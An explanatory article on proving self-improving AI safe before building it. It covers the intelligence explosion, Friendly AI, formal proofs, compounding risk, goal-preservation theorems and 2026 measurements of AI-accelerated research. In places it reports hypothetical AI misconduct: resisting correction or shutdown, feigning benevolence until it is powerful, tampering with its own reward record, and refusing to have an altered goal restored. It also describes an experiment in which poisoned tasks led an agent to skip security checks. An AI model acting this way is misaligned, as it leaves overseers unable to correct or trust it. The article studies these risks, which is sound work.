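# Proving a self-improving AI safe before building it

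## Self-improving AI, friendliness and proof

A self-improving AI changes its own code, its weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training) or its training process, or builds its successor, in ways that affect its ability to make further changes. A spam filter that adjusts to new spam does not qualify, because it gets better at filtering but not at improving itself. A self-improving system may come to differ greatly from the one its designers examined, so their assurance about the first version may not apply to the tenth. Since the early 2000s, some researchers have held that nobody should run such a system until someone has proved it safe, in roughly the way mathematicians prove theorems. Others reply that no such proof is possible, that safety does not require one, or that waiting for one would itself be dangerous.

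### From the intelligence explosion to seed AI

The idea of a self-improving AI goes back at least to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In a 1965 article, Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better machine than any human could, and the new machine could design one that was better still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the machine would have to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

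The argument leaves open how much better each machine is than the last and how long each round takes. An explosion requires the machines to get better at finding improvements faster than improvements get harder to find. If the difficulty grows faster instead, the process levels off.

Good offered no design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later introduced the term "seed AI" for a program that can learn new facts, alter its own architecture, and become highly capable through its own revisions. People would write only the seed. They could inspect it closely, but the program that eventually acted in the world would be the product of many later revisions.

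The process is now usually called recursive self-improvement. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) describes it as an idea that seemed futuristic for over half a century and became plausible only when AI systems grew competent at programming, mathematics, research and long stretches of coherent work. As an ordinary user, he also asked an AI to train as large a language model from scratch as it could. It did so from a single prompt, and when he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated several, apparently with some success. The resulting model was poor, and far less capable than the one that built it. The trial is therefore evidence that an AI can carry out many of the steps of model-building unaided, but hardly any evidence that it can build a model better than itself.

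Recursive self-improvement has no settled definition. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a formula for ordinary machine learning, h = A(B, E). Here A is the learning system, E is the experience it learns from and h is the resulting behaviour. B is the system's inductive bias, meaning the preferences that guide its choice among behaviours that fit the experience equally well. Designers normally fix B in advance. Under the paper's definition, a recursively self-improving system improves B by itself and also revises U, the procedure by which it updates B, though humans may still approve the changes. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses a stricter definition in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which requires a system to design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. The company says this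 has not yet been achieved.

On the looser definition, research prototypes already exist. Pu and colleagues describe Hyperagents, in which one AI agent modifies both a second agent that does the tasks and its own method of improving that agent. Roesner and Kohno (2026) tampered with the tasks used to measure such a system's progress, which led the improving agent to add a standing instruction to skip the check that a website is genuine. Later versions inherited the instruction and kept writing insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean ones. Inspecting the first version would not have revealed the flaw, because it was introduced later.

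### Friendly AI

Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for a very capable AI whose goals are, and remain, good for humanity, whether or not its manner is friendly. The goals have to be good at the start, and they have to survive every later change, a property known as goal preservation. These requirements are separate, because a system could lose good goals in a careless rewrite or perfectly preserve bad ones. Yudkowsky argued for proof largely because he worried that good goals might not survive a long chain of rewrites, over which small errors can accumulate.

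### What a formal proof is

A formal proof is a derivation from stated axioms in which a simple program can check every step. To prove something about software one also needs a specification, which is the precise statement of the property that the software is supposed to have. This program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```
s = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    i = i + 1
    s = s + i
return s
```

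A program's specification could be that, for every whole number n from 0 upwards, the program stops and returns n(n+1)/2. Running it with n = 10 and getting 55 tests one case, and even a million runs would leave infinitely many cases untested.

A proof covers every value of n at once. It uses a statement that holds before and after every pass through the loop, in this case "s equals i(i+1)/2, and i is at most n". At the start both s and i are 0, so the statement holds. If it holds before a pass, it also holds afterwards. The pass raises i by one and adds the new i to s, so in terms of the old i, s becomes i(i+1)/2 + (i+1). That equals (i+1)(i+2)/2, which is the same formula for the new i. Since i was below n before the pass, it is at most n afterwards. Every pass brings i one step closer to n, so the loop eventually ends. It ends when i is no longer below n, so i must then equal n, and s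 must equal n(n+1)/2.

A proof checker, such as Lean or Isabelle, confirms that each line of an argument written in a formal language follows from the axioms or from earlier lines by a permitted rule. Checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one can take years, so a user can accept a proof from a stranger or an untrustworthy AI. The user needs to trust only the checker, the axioms and the specification.

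Suppose the program can now improve itself, and it proposes to replace the loop with a single line that computes n(n+1)/2 directly, which is much faster. A gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed self-modification, and this gate could require a proof that the new version meets the old specification. Such a proof is easy to give. If the program instead proposed to halve n first, dropping any remainder, and then multiply by n+1, the result would be correct for every even n, but for n = 3 it would be 4 instead of 6. A gate that tested only 2, 10 and 100 would accept this faulty version, while one that required a proof would reject it, provided that its proof system never proves a falsehood.

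In logic, a proof system is sound if it proves only truths, and complete if it can prove every truth its language can express. Similarly, a gate that screens an AI's changes to itself is sound if it never accepts a bad change, and complete if it never rejects a good one. Either property is easy to achieve alone. For example, a gate that rejects everything is sound but useless. A gate that requires proof gives up some completeness for soundness, because it rejects good changes for which nobody has found a proof.

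Even a correct proof applies only to what it describes. Many computers store whole numbers in 32 bits, with a largest value of 2,147,483,647. On such a machine, the original loop gives correct answers up to n = 65,535. The faster version multiplies n by n+1 before halving the result, so it exceeds the limit once n reaches 46,341. The proof that both versions meet the specification is valid for mathematical integers, which have no upper limit, but on this machine the faster version fails for about 19,000 inputs that the original handled correctly.

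For arithmetic, the remedy is to write the specification in terms of the machine's numbers instead of mathematical ones. For an AI that acts in the world, the corresponding description is its world model, which has to cover whatever part of the world its actions can affect.

The specification can also be too weak. For example, "the result is never negative" is true of the summing program, but also of a program that always returns 0.

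### Three meanings of "provably friendly"

The phrase "provably friendly" has covered three different claims, and people who argue about it do not always have the same one in mind.

The most literal use of proof is for the designers to prove that their system is safe before they first run it. This is closest to the summing program, since humans write the specification and have the finished proof. For a self-improving AI, though, the theorem has to cover everything the system might become, because a theorem about only the initial version no longer applies once the system rewrites itself.

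The AI can also use proof itself, adopting a change to itself only after proving that the change preserves its goals. The best-known related design is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. A proof that a change preserves the AI's goals would protect a bad starting goal as well as a good one, so designers need some other way to ensure that the starting goal is good.

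In its loosest sense, "provable" describes a design whose builders rigorously understand why each part works and have thought hard about what they want from it, with no theorem involved. Debugging offers an analogy. A programmer facing a fault in unfamiliar code can patch the spot where the symptom shows until it goes away, or can learn how the program works and find the mistaken idea behind the fault. The second approach is slower but less likely to break something else. Someone who wants AI built that way is not asking for a safety theorem, so showing that no complete one can exist does not answer them. But outsiders cannot check the builders' understanding as they could check a proof. They have to take the builders' word for it or acquire the same understanding themselves.

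Yudkowsky's formulation combined two of these. He wrote of programmers with strong insight into intelligence who create a mind whose later changes to itself are provably correct, or at least provably not catastrophic. His formulation does not include a proof by the designers that the whole system is harmless, although "provably friendly" most naturally suggests one.

### Self-improvement in 2026

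The AI agents that now help to build their successors are rather different from a seed AI, which would rewrite its own source code without human involvement. These agents write software, run experiments and analyse results inside a company whose staff choose the goals and approve the training runs.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research and development its own models do. Mint, in *AI's role in building AI surging?*, reported that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. The measure uses a scale by the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy with no human in the loop. "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3, close collaboration under human direction, or above, and none was at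 AL5. Anthropic rated itself using Slack messages and other internal records, and called the index a prototype.

Good's argument depends on how much AI speeds up research, not on what share of the work it does. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company judged in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

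METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It published the results on 5 November. Progress on the company's own index of benchmark scores since October 2025 had run at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but warned that this figure was very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

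The index may exaggerate the real gain because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and METR thought that progress in the comparison period might have been unusually slow. Allowing for such doubts, METR put the true figure between 1.3 and 3. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these quick Slack polls as very weak evidence. An earlier estimate, in the documentation for the model Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because it counted models that Anthropic had not released, so the increase does not necessarily mean that research sped up in between. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

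Five days later Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the stock-market filing of 10 November, in which the company based its determination on what it expected "from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed in current models. In documentation dated one day earlier, the company judged that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

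None of this settles whether each improvement will speed up the next, as Good imagined. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the following 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the work and had little confidence in the conclusion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but might be able to "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

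For now, people are part of the approval process, but how much protection they provide depends on whether they can follow what they approve. Conitzer compares them to a judge who decides on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, he argues, people will find it even harder to overrule a superhuman AI that vouches for its more capable successor.

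## Why a proof was thought necessary before the first run

If people cannot reliably judge each successor as it arrives, they have to settle the question of safety earlier, while they can still follow how the system works. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes what is at stake and what a design would have to withstand. The comparison with proofs in chip design comes from "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (Yudkowsky, 2006), a chapter drafted for a book published in 2008. Across the two works, Yudkowsky argues that an early mistake may be impossible to undo, that tests on a weak system may not predict how a strong one behaves, and that small errors add up over many rewrites.

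### Mistakes that nobody can undo

While an AI is less capable than its programmers, they can change its code without its agreement. Once it is much more capable, Yudkowsky argued, it may resist correction and would probably succeed. Any fault in its goals that nobody has noticed by then is permanent. The 2001 text therefore rules out designs that depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because these might work for a while and then fail completely. It also recommends assuming that nobody can restrain the AI by force.

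Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture from March 2008, argued that forbidding a system to rewrite itself would not stop it from doing so. If rewriting serves a capable system's goals, the system will treat any barrier as a problem to solve. Without access to its own machine code, it could build a second program to do the altered computation, or run a new layer of software on top of its code and change only that layer.

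How much this premise matters depends on how much warning the programmers get. If capability grows slowly, they have many chances to find a fault while they are still in charge. Yudkowsky thought a sudden jump likely, and compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, where the number of further fissions each fission caused determined whether the reaction grew or died out. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 others, one improvement produces an expected total of about 1,700 before the process dies out. At 1.0006 the expected total has no limit, although the two systems would look almost identical at first. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic is not such a jump, but it does not rule one out, because a process just below the threshold would also look gradual.

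### What tests on a weak system leave open

Yudkowsky's main example was a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train machines to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then use that recogniser to reward more intelligent machines. A weak AI can earn the reward only by doing things that make people smile, so it passes every test. A vastly more powerful one might earn more by covering the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces, if the recogniser counts those too. The programmers could not have caught this problem by testing the weak AI, because it had no means of doing the same.

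In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a system learns from rewards, with one particular algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. His objection to the technical description is fair, but the underlying worry remains, because any learned measure of happiness has been checked only in situations that arose during development. Hibbard had by then replaced his proposal with one in which people's expressions of agreement would keep correcting the recogniser. This helps as long as people can still make corrections, which the first premise puts in doubt.

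Tests can also mislead because a system may change its behavior when it is tested. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues pointed out in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010) that an AI with harmful goals might imitate a benevolent one until it was powerful enough to stop pretending, since its makers would destroy it if they discovered those goals. More tests of the same kind would not expose such a system, because it would behave well in each of them.

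### A chip with 155 million transistors

Chip designers already face a version of this problem. They can't patch a faulty transistor after the chip ships, and a chip with 155 million transistors has many places for a mistake. Yudkowsky described a method in which a person chooses the intermediate results, a theorem-proving program works out the formal steps between them, and a much simpler program checks every step. The person has to guide the proof because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, leaving too many for a program to search unaided. People overlook errors in long proofs, but he wrote that with mechanical checking, a proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as a proof of ten.

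He suggested that an advanced AI might combine these abilities when it rewrites its own code, and so stay "knowably stable in its goals" through many changes. He called this one way to achieve stability and did not develop it further. The chapter argues that the problem of Friendly AI must be solved before anyone builds a general AI, but it does not show that the solution has to be a formal proof. A reader could accept all its premises and still prefer another method that was reliable enough. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher whose praise appears at the front of the 2001 text, later rejected the whole argument for waiting.

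The 2010 paper explains that a chip is a promising place for proof because code runs there almost perfectly predictably. It may therefore be possible to guarantee what an AI is trying to do and how it will rewrite itself, even though nobody can guarantee what will happen when it acts in the world. For example, inspecting the program of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, could not have established that it would win, but could have shown that it searched for winning positions and not losing ones. If a tactic fails, the AI can revise its beliefs about the world and try another. A bad self-modification is more serious because it may damage the part of the system that does the revising.

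Proving a self-improving AI safe is unlike proving that a chip multiplies correctly, because multiplication has an exact definition and nobody has an equally exact statement of what is good for humanity. The AI would also have to ensure that the proof's guarantee still held for new designs its makers never saw, whereas a chip does not change after it leaves the factory.

### The arithmetic of many changes

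Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined an AI that makes a million code changes in sequence and must avoid catastrophe on every one. Suppose each change has the same chance p of going catastrophically wrong, regardless of whether any others do. Each change is then safe with probability 1 − p, so a sequence of n changes is safe with probability (1 − p)^n.

| Risk per change | 1,000 changes | 1 million changes | 1 billion changes |
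|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 37% | almost 0 |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 37% |

The figure of 37% recurs because the chance of getting through n changes, each with a small risk p, is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−np). That is about 37% whenever np = 1. For a 99% chance of getting through a million changes, each can carry a risk of at most about 1 in 100 million. Even that risk is too high if the changes never stop, because any fixed risk above zero eventually drives the chance of survival towards zero.

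The million is an illustration, not a forecast. A company that trained 20 successors, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe, would have a 98% chance of avoiding one. But fewer steps do not make the whole process safer if each step changes far more of the system, and a newly trained model may differ from its predecessor in every weight. An estimate as low as 1 in 1,000 per step would then be hard to justify.

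The risk can also vary from one change to the next. Let p_n be the probability that the nth change fails, given that all the earlier ones succeeded, and suppose that no p_n equals 1. The chance of never failing is then the infinite product (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)(1 − p_3)…, which is above zero exactly when the sum p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + … is finite.

If the sum of the risks grows without limit, the chance that every change succeeds is zero, because 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), and so the chance that the first n changes all succeed is at most e raised to minus the sum of their risks. If the sum is finite, the risks after some point add up to less than one half. The chance of any failure after that point is at most that total, so the chance of avoiding one is more than one half. Only finitely many changes came before, each with some chance of success, so multiplying by those chances still leaves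 a number above zero.

If the risk of failure at each change falls towards zero too slowly, the system will still almost certainly fail eventually. With risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving n changes is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … = 1/(n+1), or about one in a million after a million changes. If the risks are the squares of these, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of survival never falls below one half.

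So the total risk of an endless series of changes can stay small without certainty at any step, as long as the risk of each change shrinks quickly enough. The statistical risk budget, a later part of the subject, builds on this by capping the total in advance. The requirement is still severe, because if the total is to stay within 1% and the risks fall in proportion to 1/n², the millionth change can have a risk of only about 6 in a quadrillion. Ordinary testing could not directly establish a risk that low, but a sound proof would make it plausible, because once the axioms, the specification and the checker are right, each further proved change adds almost no new risk.

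### Shared faults and repairs

That advantage of proof comes from dropping the assumption that failures are independent. Real changes to an AI would share a gate, a specification and much of their code, so their failures would tend to be correlated. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the gate has a flaw that lets through one catastrophic change in every 100,000, and that without the flaw it lets through none. The average risk per change is then one in a million. If failures were independent at that rate, the chance of surviving a million changes would be 37%. Here it is about 90%, because almost all the risk depends on whether the gate has the flaw.

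Correlation therefore improves the odds over a long series, but it also makes the first version matter more. Designers who use a proof-based gate rely heavily on its specification and axioms being right, and later proofs will not reveal errors in them. This is a better reason to do the work before the first run than the compounding formula alone. A record of successful changes helps only a little. Ten successes would be strong evidence against a flaw that ruins half of all changes, but almost none against a flaw that ruins one in 100,000.

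A second gate helps only if it catches bad changes that the first one misses. If each gate misses one bad change in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a million, but if they always miss the same changes, the rate stays at one in 1,000.

The formula also assumes that every failure is permanent. Suppose one change in a million is bad, but people or the system itself catch and reverse 99% of the bad changes before they do harm. The risk of a lasting failure falls to 1 in 100 million per change, and the chance of getting through a million changes rises from 37% to 99%. This is realistic for many bugs, such as one that slows the system's planning, which the system has good reason to find and fix.

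A fault in the part that judges changes is much harder to repair, since it may lead the system to label good changes as bad and bad ones as good. In Roesner and Kohno's experiment, later rounds of improvement did not remove the insecure instruction. Neither the compounding formula nor a high rate of ordinary bug-fixing shows how often such faults would be caught, which depends on whether anything outside the damaged part can still recognise the original goal.

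### Whether a system would protect its own goals

The AI itself might be the best protector of that goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) gave goal protection as an example of a "drive", his word for a tendency that will be present in sufficiently advanced AI systems unless designers explicitly counteract it. His argument concerns systems that act as if they had a utility function, a rule that scores each outcome by how desirable it is. A rational system chooses the action with the highest expected score.

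Suppose a system values only winning games of chess, and expects to win 1,000 of them if it keeps this goal. Someone offers to modify it so that it would care only about draughts, win 1,000 games of draughts and never play chess again. The system refuses because it judges the offer by its current goal, and by that goal the modified future is worth nothing. Omohundro (2008) added that a system which wrongly altered the description of its goals would act against its present goals for its entire future, so it should first analyse any modification very carefully.

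Yudkowsky made the same point in reply to people who thought Friendly AI was impossible because an AI could always rewrite its constraints. He argued that being able to change one's motives is not a reason to change them. He wrote that he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die.

Omohundro gave three exceptions. A goal could refer to its own stored description, so that the system could satisfy it only by changing that description. Storing the goal could take so many resources that deleting rarely used parts was worthwhile. The third, which he credited to Carl Shulman, is more realistic. A system might give itself a real desire for revenge and show it to its rivals, because a threat it would certainly carry out could deter them. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation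 of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, likewise argued that an artificial general intelligence might change its utility function to become better at cooperating and bargaining.

Even without such exceptions, a system with a reason to preserve its goal may be unable to do so. The 2010 paper predicts that most utility functions will be stable only if the AI "can correctly project the result of its own self-modifications". A system might replace the code that evaluates its goals with a faster version that gives the same results in every case the system has considered but different results in others, just as the faster summing program failed on a 32-bit machine despite its proof.

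The system may also have trouble identifying its own goal. Omohundro expected that the first designers might leave the goal implicit in a complicated algorithm, so the system would have to work out what its goal was before it could protect it. If the system got this wrong, or if the designers had given it the wrong goal, it would protect the wrong goal. For example, a chess machine built to maximise the number in its internal record of wins has reason to raise that number directly instead of playing, and to stop anyone from correcting this.

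Once a mistaken change has altered the system's goal, the system evaluates any proposal to restore the old goal by the new one. It therefore has a reason to refuse the repair, just as the original system had a reason to refuse the mistaken change.

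## What the theorem would have to say

A designer who wanted to prove a self-improving AI safe before running it would need a theorem of roughly this form:

```
If    the hardware behaves as H describes,
and   the world behaves as W describes,
and   the first system runs the program A0,
then  A0 and all its successors A1, A2, A3, ... have property F.
```

H and W are assumptions (W is the world model), and F is the specification. The Guaranteed Safe AI framework, a later proposal for proofs about AI, divides the task similarly.

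The natural method is the one that worked for the summing loop. The designer shows first that A0 has F, and then that any system with F creates only successors with F. The second step fails for many choices of F. Suppose F is "never sends an email without permission". A system can obey this rule and still write a successor that breaks it. The designer can strengthen F to "no chain of successors, however long, leads to a system that sends an email without permission". The second step is then trivial, because any successor of a system with this property also has it. But the claim about A0 becomes much harder to prove, since it now depends on which future programs A0's gate will accept. If the gates of those programs also work by proof, the designer runs into the Löbian obstacle, a limit on what a system can prove about its own methods of proof.

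"Successor" also needs a definition. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, note that a system may change itself indirectly, by influencing its operators or the development of a later AI. If the theorem covers only programs that A0 overwrites itself with, it does not apply to a model that A0 helped a company train.

F has to establish that each change is acceptable when the system adopts it, that the requirements still hold once later versions inherit the change, and that a revised improvement procedure still checks updates properly. Pu and colleagues treat these as separate claims.

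### Choosing the property

The most ambitious choice of F is that the system acts on human values. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known proposal for what that might mean. In its example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who cares about what Fred wants would not simply hand him box A. Yudkowsky's AI would likewise work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together, and it would act where those wishes agreed. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to steer the world towards one particular outcome. Where the wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory, a young AI would call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

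This F would allow the system's goal to change. Yudkowsky meant the extrapolation as a starting point that humanity's extrapolated wishes could rewrite or abolish, so the theorem would have to show that those wishes called for every replacement. Nobody knows how to state that formally. Even expressions like "know more" seem to involve value judgements, according to *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital. Given an exact definition, a proof could still show only that the system follows it, not that the definition captures what people would want. The page describes the idea as far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI and recommends starting with a system that carries out limited tasks.

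A short list of forbidden outcomes is much easier to write down. An engineer could define a ban on opening network connections exactly, because it refers only to the machine. But a ban on creating dangerous pathogens would need a definition of "dangerous" and a model of biology. A proof that the system obeys every ban on the list would not show that it is useful, since a program that does nothing also obeys them. Nor would the proof rule out harms missing from the list.

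For a similar reason, Yudkowsky criticised short lists of principles meant to serve as an AI's whole morality. If human psychology has hundreds of drives and a list captures ten of them, an AI that follows the list might protect people from harm by taking away their liberty. The problem is milder for a list of bans on a system with limited abilities, because such a system could do less harm without breaking a ban.

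F could instead require only that every successor pursues whatever goal the designers gave A0. A proof of this wouldn't show whether the goal is good, but researchers could work on it before anyone had settled what "good" means. Ramana Kumar, a safety researcher at DeepMind, defended this approach in an interview. Creighton (2019) reports in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* that the technical definition of a safe agent is one that consistently takes actions leading to the desired outcomes, whatever those are. Kumar argued that building such an agent is "largely independent of what 'safe' means". Much of the difficulty is in making an agent do anything reliably, by a method that keeps working as the agent becomes more capable.

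Yudkowsky had divided the work in much the same way in 2004. He thought that maintaining a well-specified goal through self-modification was relatively straightforward in theory, and that designing a goal that would not lead an AI to wipe out humanity was much harder.

### Which agents keep their goals

Omohundro's chess player refused to switch to draughts because it judged the switch by its current goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out mathematically when this reasoning holds. Their agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing its next action based on everything it has done and observed so far. Each step earns a utility between 0 and 1 and counts γ times as much as the step before, where γ is a discount factor less than 1. The highest possible total is therefore 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), or 100 if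 γ is 0.99.

Every action consists of something the agent does in the world and its choice of policy or utility function for the next step. The agent can choose any policy or utility function at any time. This exaggerates what real systems can do, but it means a guarantee for this agent also covers agents with less power to change themselves.

Everitt and colleagues compared agents that value the future in different ways.

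| Agent | Goal it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow later | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have by then | Either the current or the changed one | Wants to change its goal |
| Ignorant | Its current goal | The current one, whatever it changes | Does not care whether it changes |
| Realistic | Its current goal | The changed one | Makes only harmless changes |

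Suppose a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent has no better option, because after the change it expects the maximum value of 1/(1 − γ) however badly it plays. It then has no reason to win at chess, but it may have a reason to stop anyone from restoring the old function. Everitt and colleagues warn that agents built to maximise their reward at each step, as in reinforcement learning, have this incentive.

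An ignorant agent assumes that its current policy will choose all its later actions, even after it has replaced that policy. It therefore rates keeping a good policy and adopting a useless one equally, so it could damage itself by accident.

A realistic agent rejects the chess bug because it foresees that its later self would stop trying to win, which is bad by its present goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will act just as well by the original goal. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the current policy picks the best action by that goal, but a replacement would choose badly after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation some probability, so it expects the replacement to do strictly worse than its current policy. It therefore rejects the replacement, and any policy it does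 adopt will also choose well at the next step.

A realistic agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but never in a way that serves its original goal less well. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reached a similar conclusion for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain. The later theorem also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

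The theorem has gaps that matter for safety. It does not rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened, since this changes what the agent observes, not its goal. A realistic agent also protects a bad goal as firmly as a good one. If designers intend its goal to change as it learns more about human values, it has a reason to modify itself to stop learning, because it judges the future by its current goal.

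This limits Kumar's separation. If "safe" includes accepting correction, designers cannot first build an agent that preserves whatever goal it is given and then supply the right one. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to convert a goal into one that accepts updates sent through designated channels. Under stated conditions, the converted goal serves the original at least as well as any other goal that accepts updates, and the conversion removes the incentive for deliberate self-modification. But people may still be unable to interrupt a system whose goal accepts updates.

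An agent may also lose the ability to learn from correction without resisting it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) draws on work by Wang and colleagues, who found that changes that raise an agent's expected performance can weaken its ability to learn later. If the agent keeps enlarging the range of hypotheses it can represent, a limited number of corrections may no longer teach it how to behave in new cases. F would then have to protect the agent's ability to learn as well as its goal.

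### Agents that are almost rational

The theorem about realistic agents assumes the agent always finds the best action, which no real system does in a complicated environment. Tětek and colleagues asked what happens if the agent's choices can fall short of the best by up to a small amount ε in total discounted utility.

At the start, the agent discounts a loss of δ at step t to γ^(t−1) × δ. It can therefore adopt a later policy that loses δ as long as this discounted loss is at most ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). This limit grows exponentially with t until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), the most the agent could lose.

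With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the agent can lose about 0.03 of a possible 100 after 100 steps, about 1.5 after 500, and all of it after about 920. Heavier discounting speeds up the decline. With γ = 0.9 and the same ε, the maximum is 10 and the agent can lose all of it after 66 steps.

These are worst cases in a model where nobody can correct the agent, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would deteriorate. If people cared as little about later steps as the discounting implies, they would count the loss as at most ε. But designers may discount the future only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, in which case later losses matter as much as earlier ones.

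An agent that optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong knowledge does not get worse over time, because it never adopts a change it believes is harmful. For example, if its utility function is off by at most 0.01 at every step and γ is 0.99, it can lose at most 2 of the possible 100 from any point onwards. But the loss can be very large even though it does not grow. If the agent's probabilities for its next observation are off by one percentage point, the upper limit on the loss is 99.5, and the true worst case is at least half of that.

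The outline theorem therefore needs more than a nearly optimal A0 at the start. It also needs a limit on later losses that does not loosen with time, and a world model accurate enough that small errors do not add up.

### A true theorem and a broken cipher

A proof about an agent's decisions applies to a real machine only if its assumptions hold for that machine. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated the danger of false assumptions at the start of *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, using an encryption system that Michael Rabin described in 1979.

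In Rabin's encryption system, the recipient chooses two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product, n. To encrypt a number, a sender squares it, divides by n and sends the remainder. To decrypt it, the recipient has to find a number whose square leaves the same remainder when divided by n. This is easy for someone who knows the primes. Rabin proved that anyone who could do it efficiently without knowing them could also factor n efficiently, and nobody knows a fast way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer.

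Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker might trick the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice. Suppose n is 77. The attacker squares 10 to get 100, divides by 77, and asks the user to decrypt the remainder, 23. Modulo 77, 23 has four square roots, 10, 32, 45 and 67, and the user might return 32. The difference between 32 and 10 is 22, which shares the factor 11 with 77, so the attacker now knows the secret primes, 7 and 11. If the user returns 10 or 67, the attacker tries again with another number.

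Rabin's theorem remained true, but its proof covered only attackers who work alone. In this attack the user supplied the square roots, and the theorem shows that repeatedly finding square roots is enough to factor n.

Muehlhauser gave two other ways that assumptions can fail. Rabin's proof relies on factoring being hard, which mathematicians believe but have not proved. Security proofs also usually ignore the physical computer, but attackers have broken some systems by analysing the computer's power use or radiation.

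Muehlhauser concluded that proofs increase confidence but don't guarantee anything. He summarised MIRI's message on Friendly AI as "If we prove it correct, it might work", and added that it definitely would not work without a proof. His examples show that proved systems can fail, but they don't support the claim that a proof is necessary.

The computer scientist Stan Franklin objected more bluntly. Asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before attempting general AI, he replied that proofs occur only in mathematics. He was right that nobody can prove a statement about a physical machine without assumptions, but proofs in engineering are always conditional. Chip designers prove that a circuit multiplies correctly if its transistors behave as specified, then use measurements to justify that assumption. Franklin's objection therefore does not rule out the outline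 theorem, but the theorem is only as useful as the evidence for H and W.

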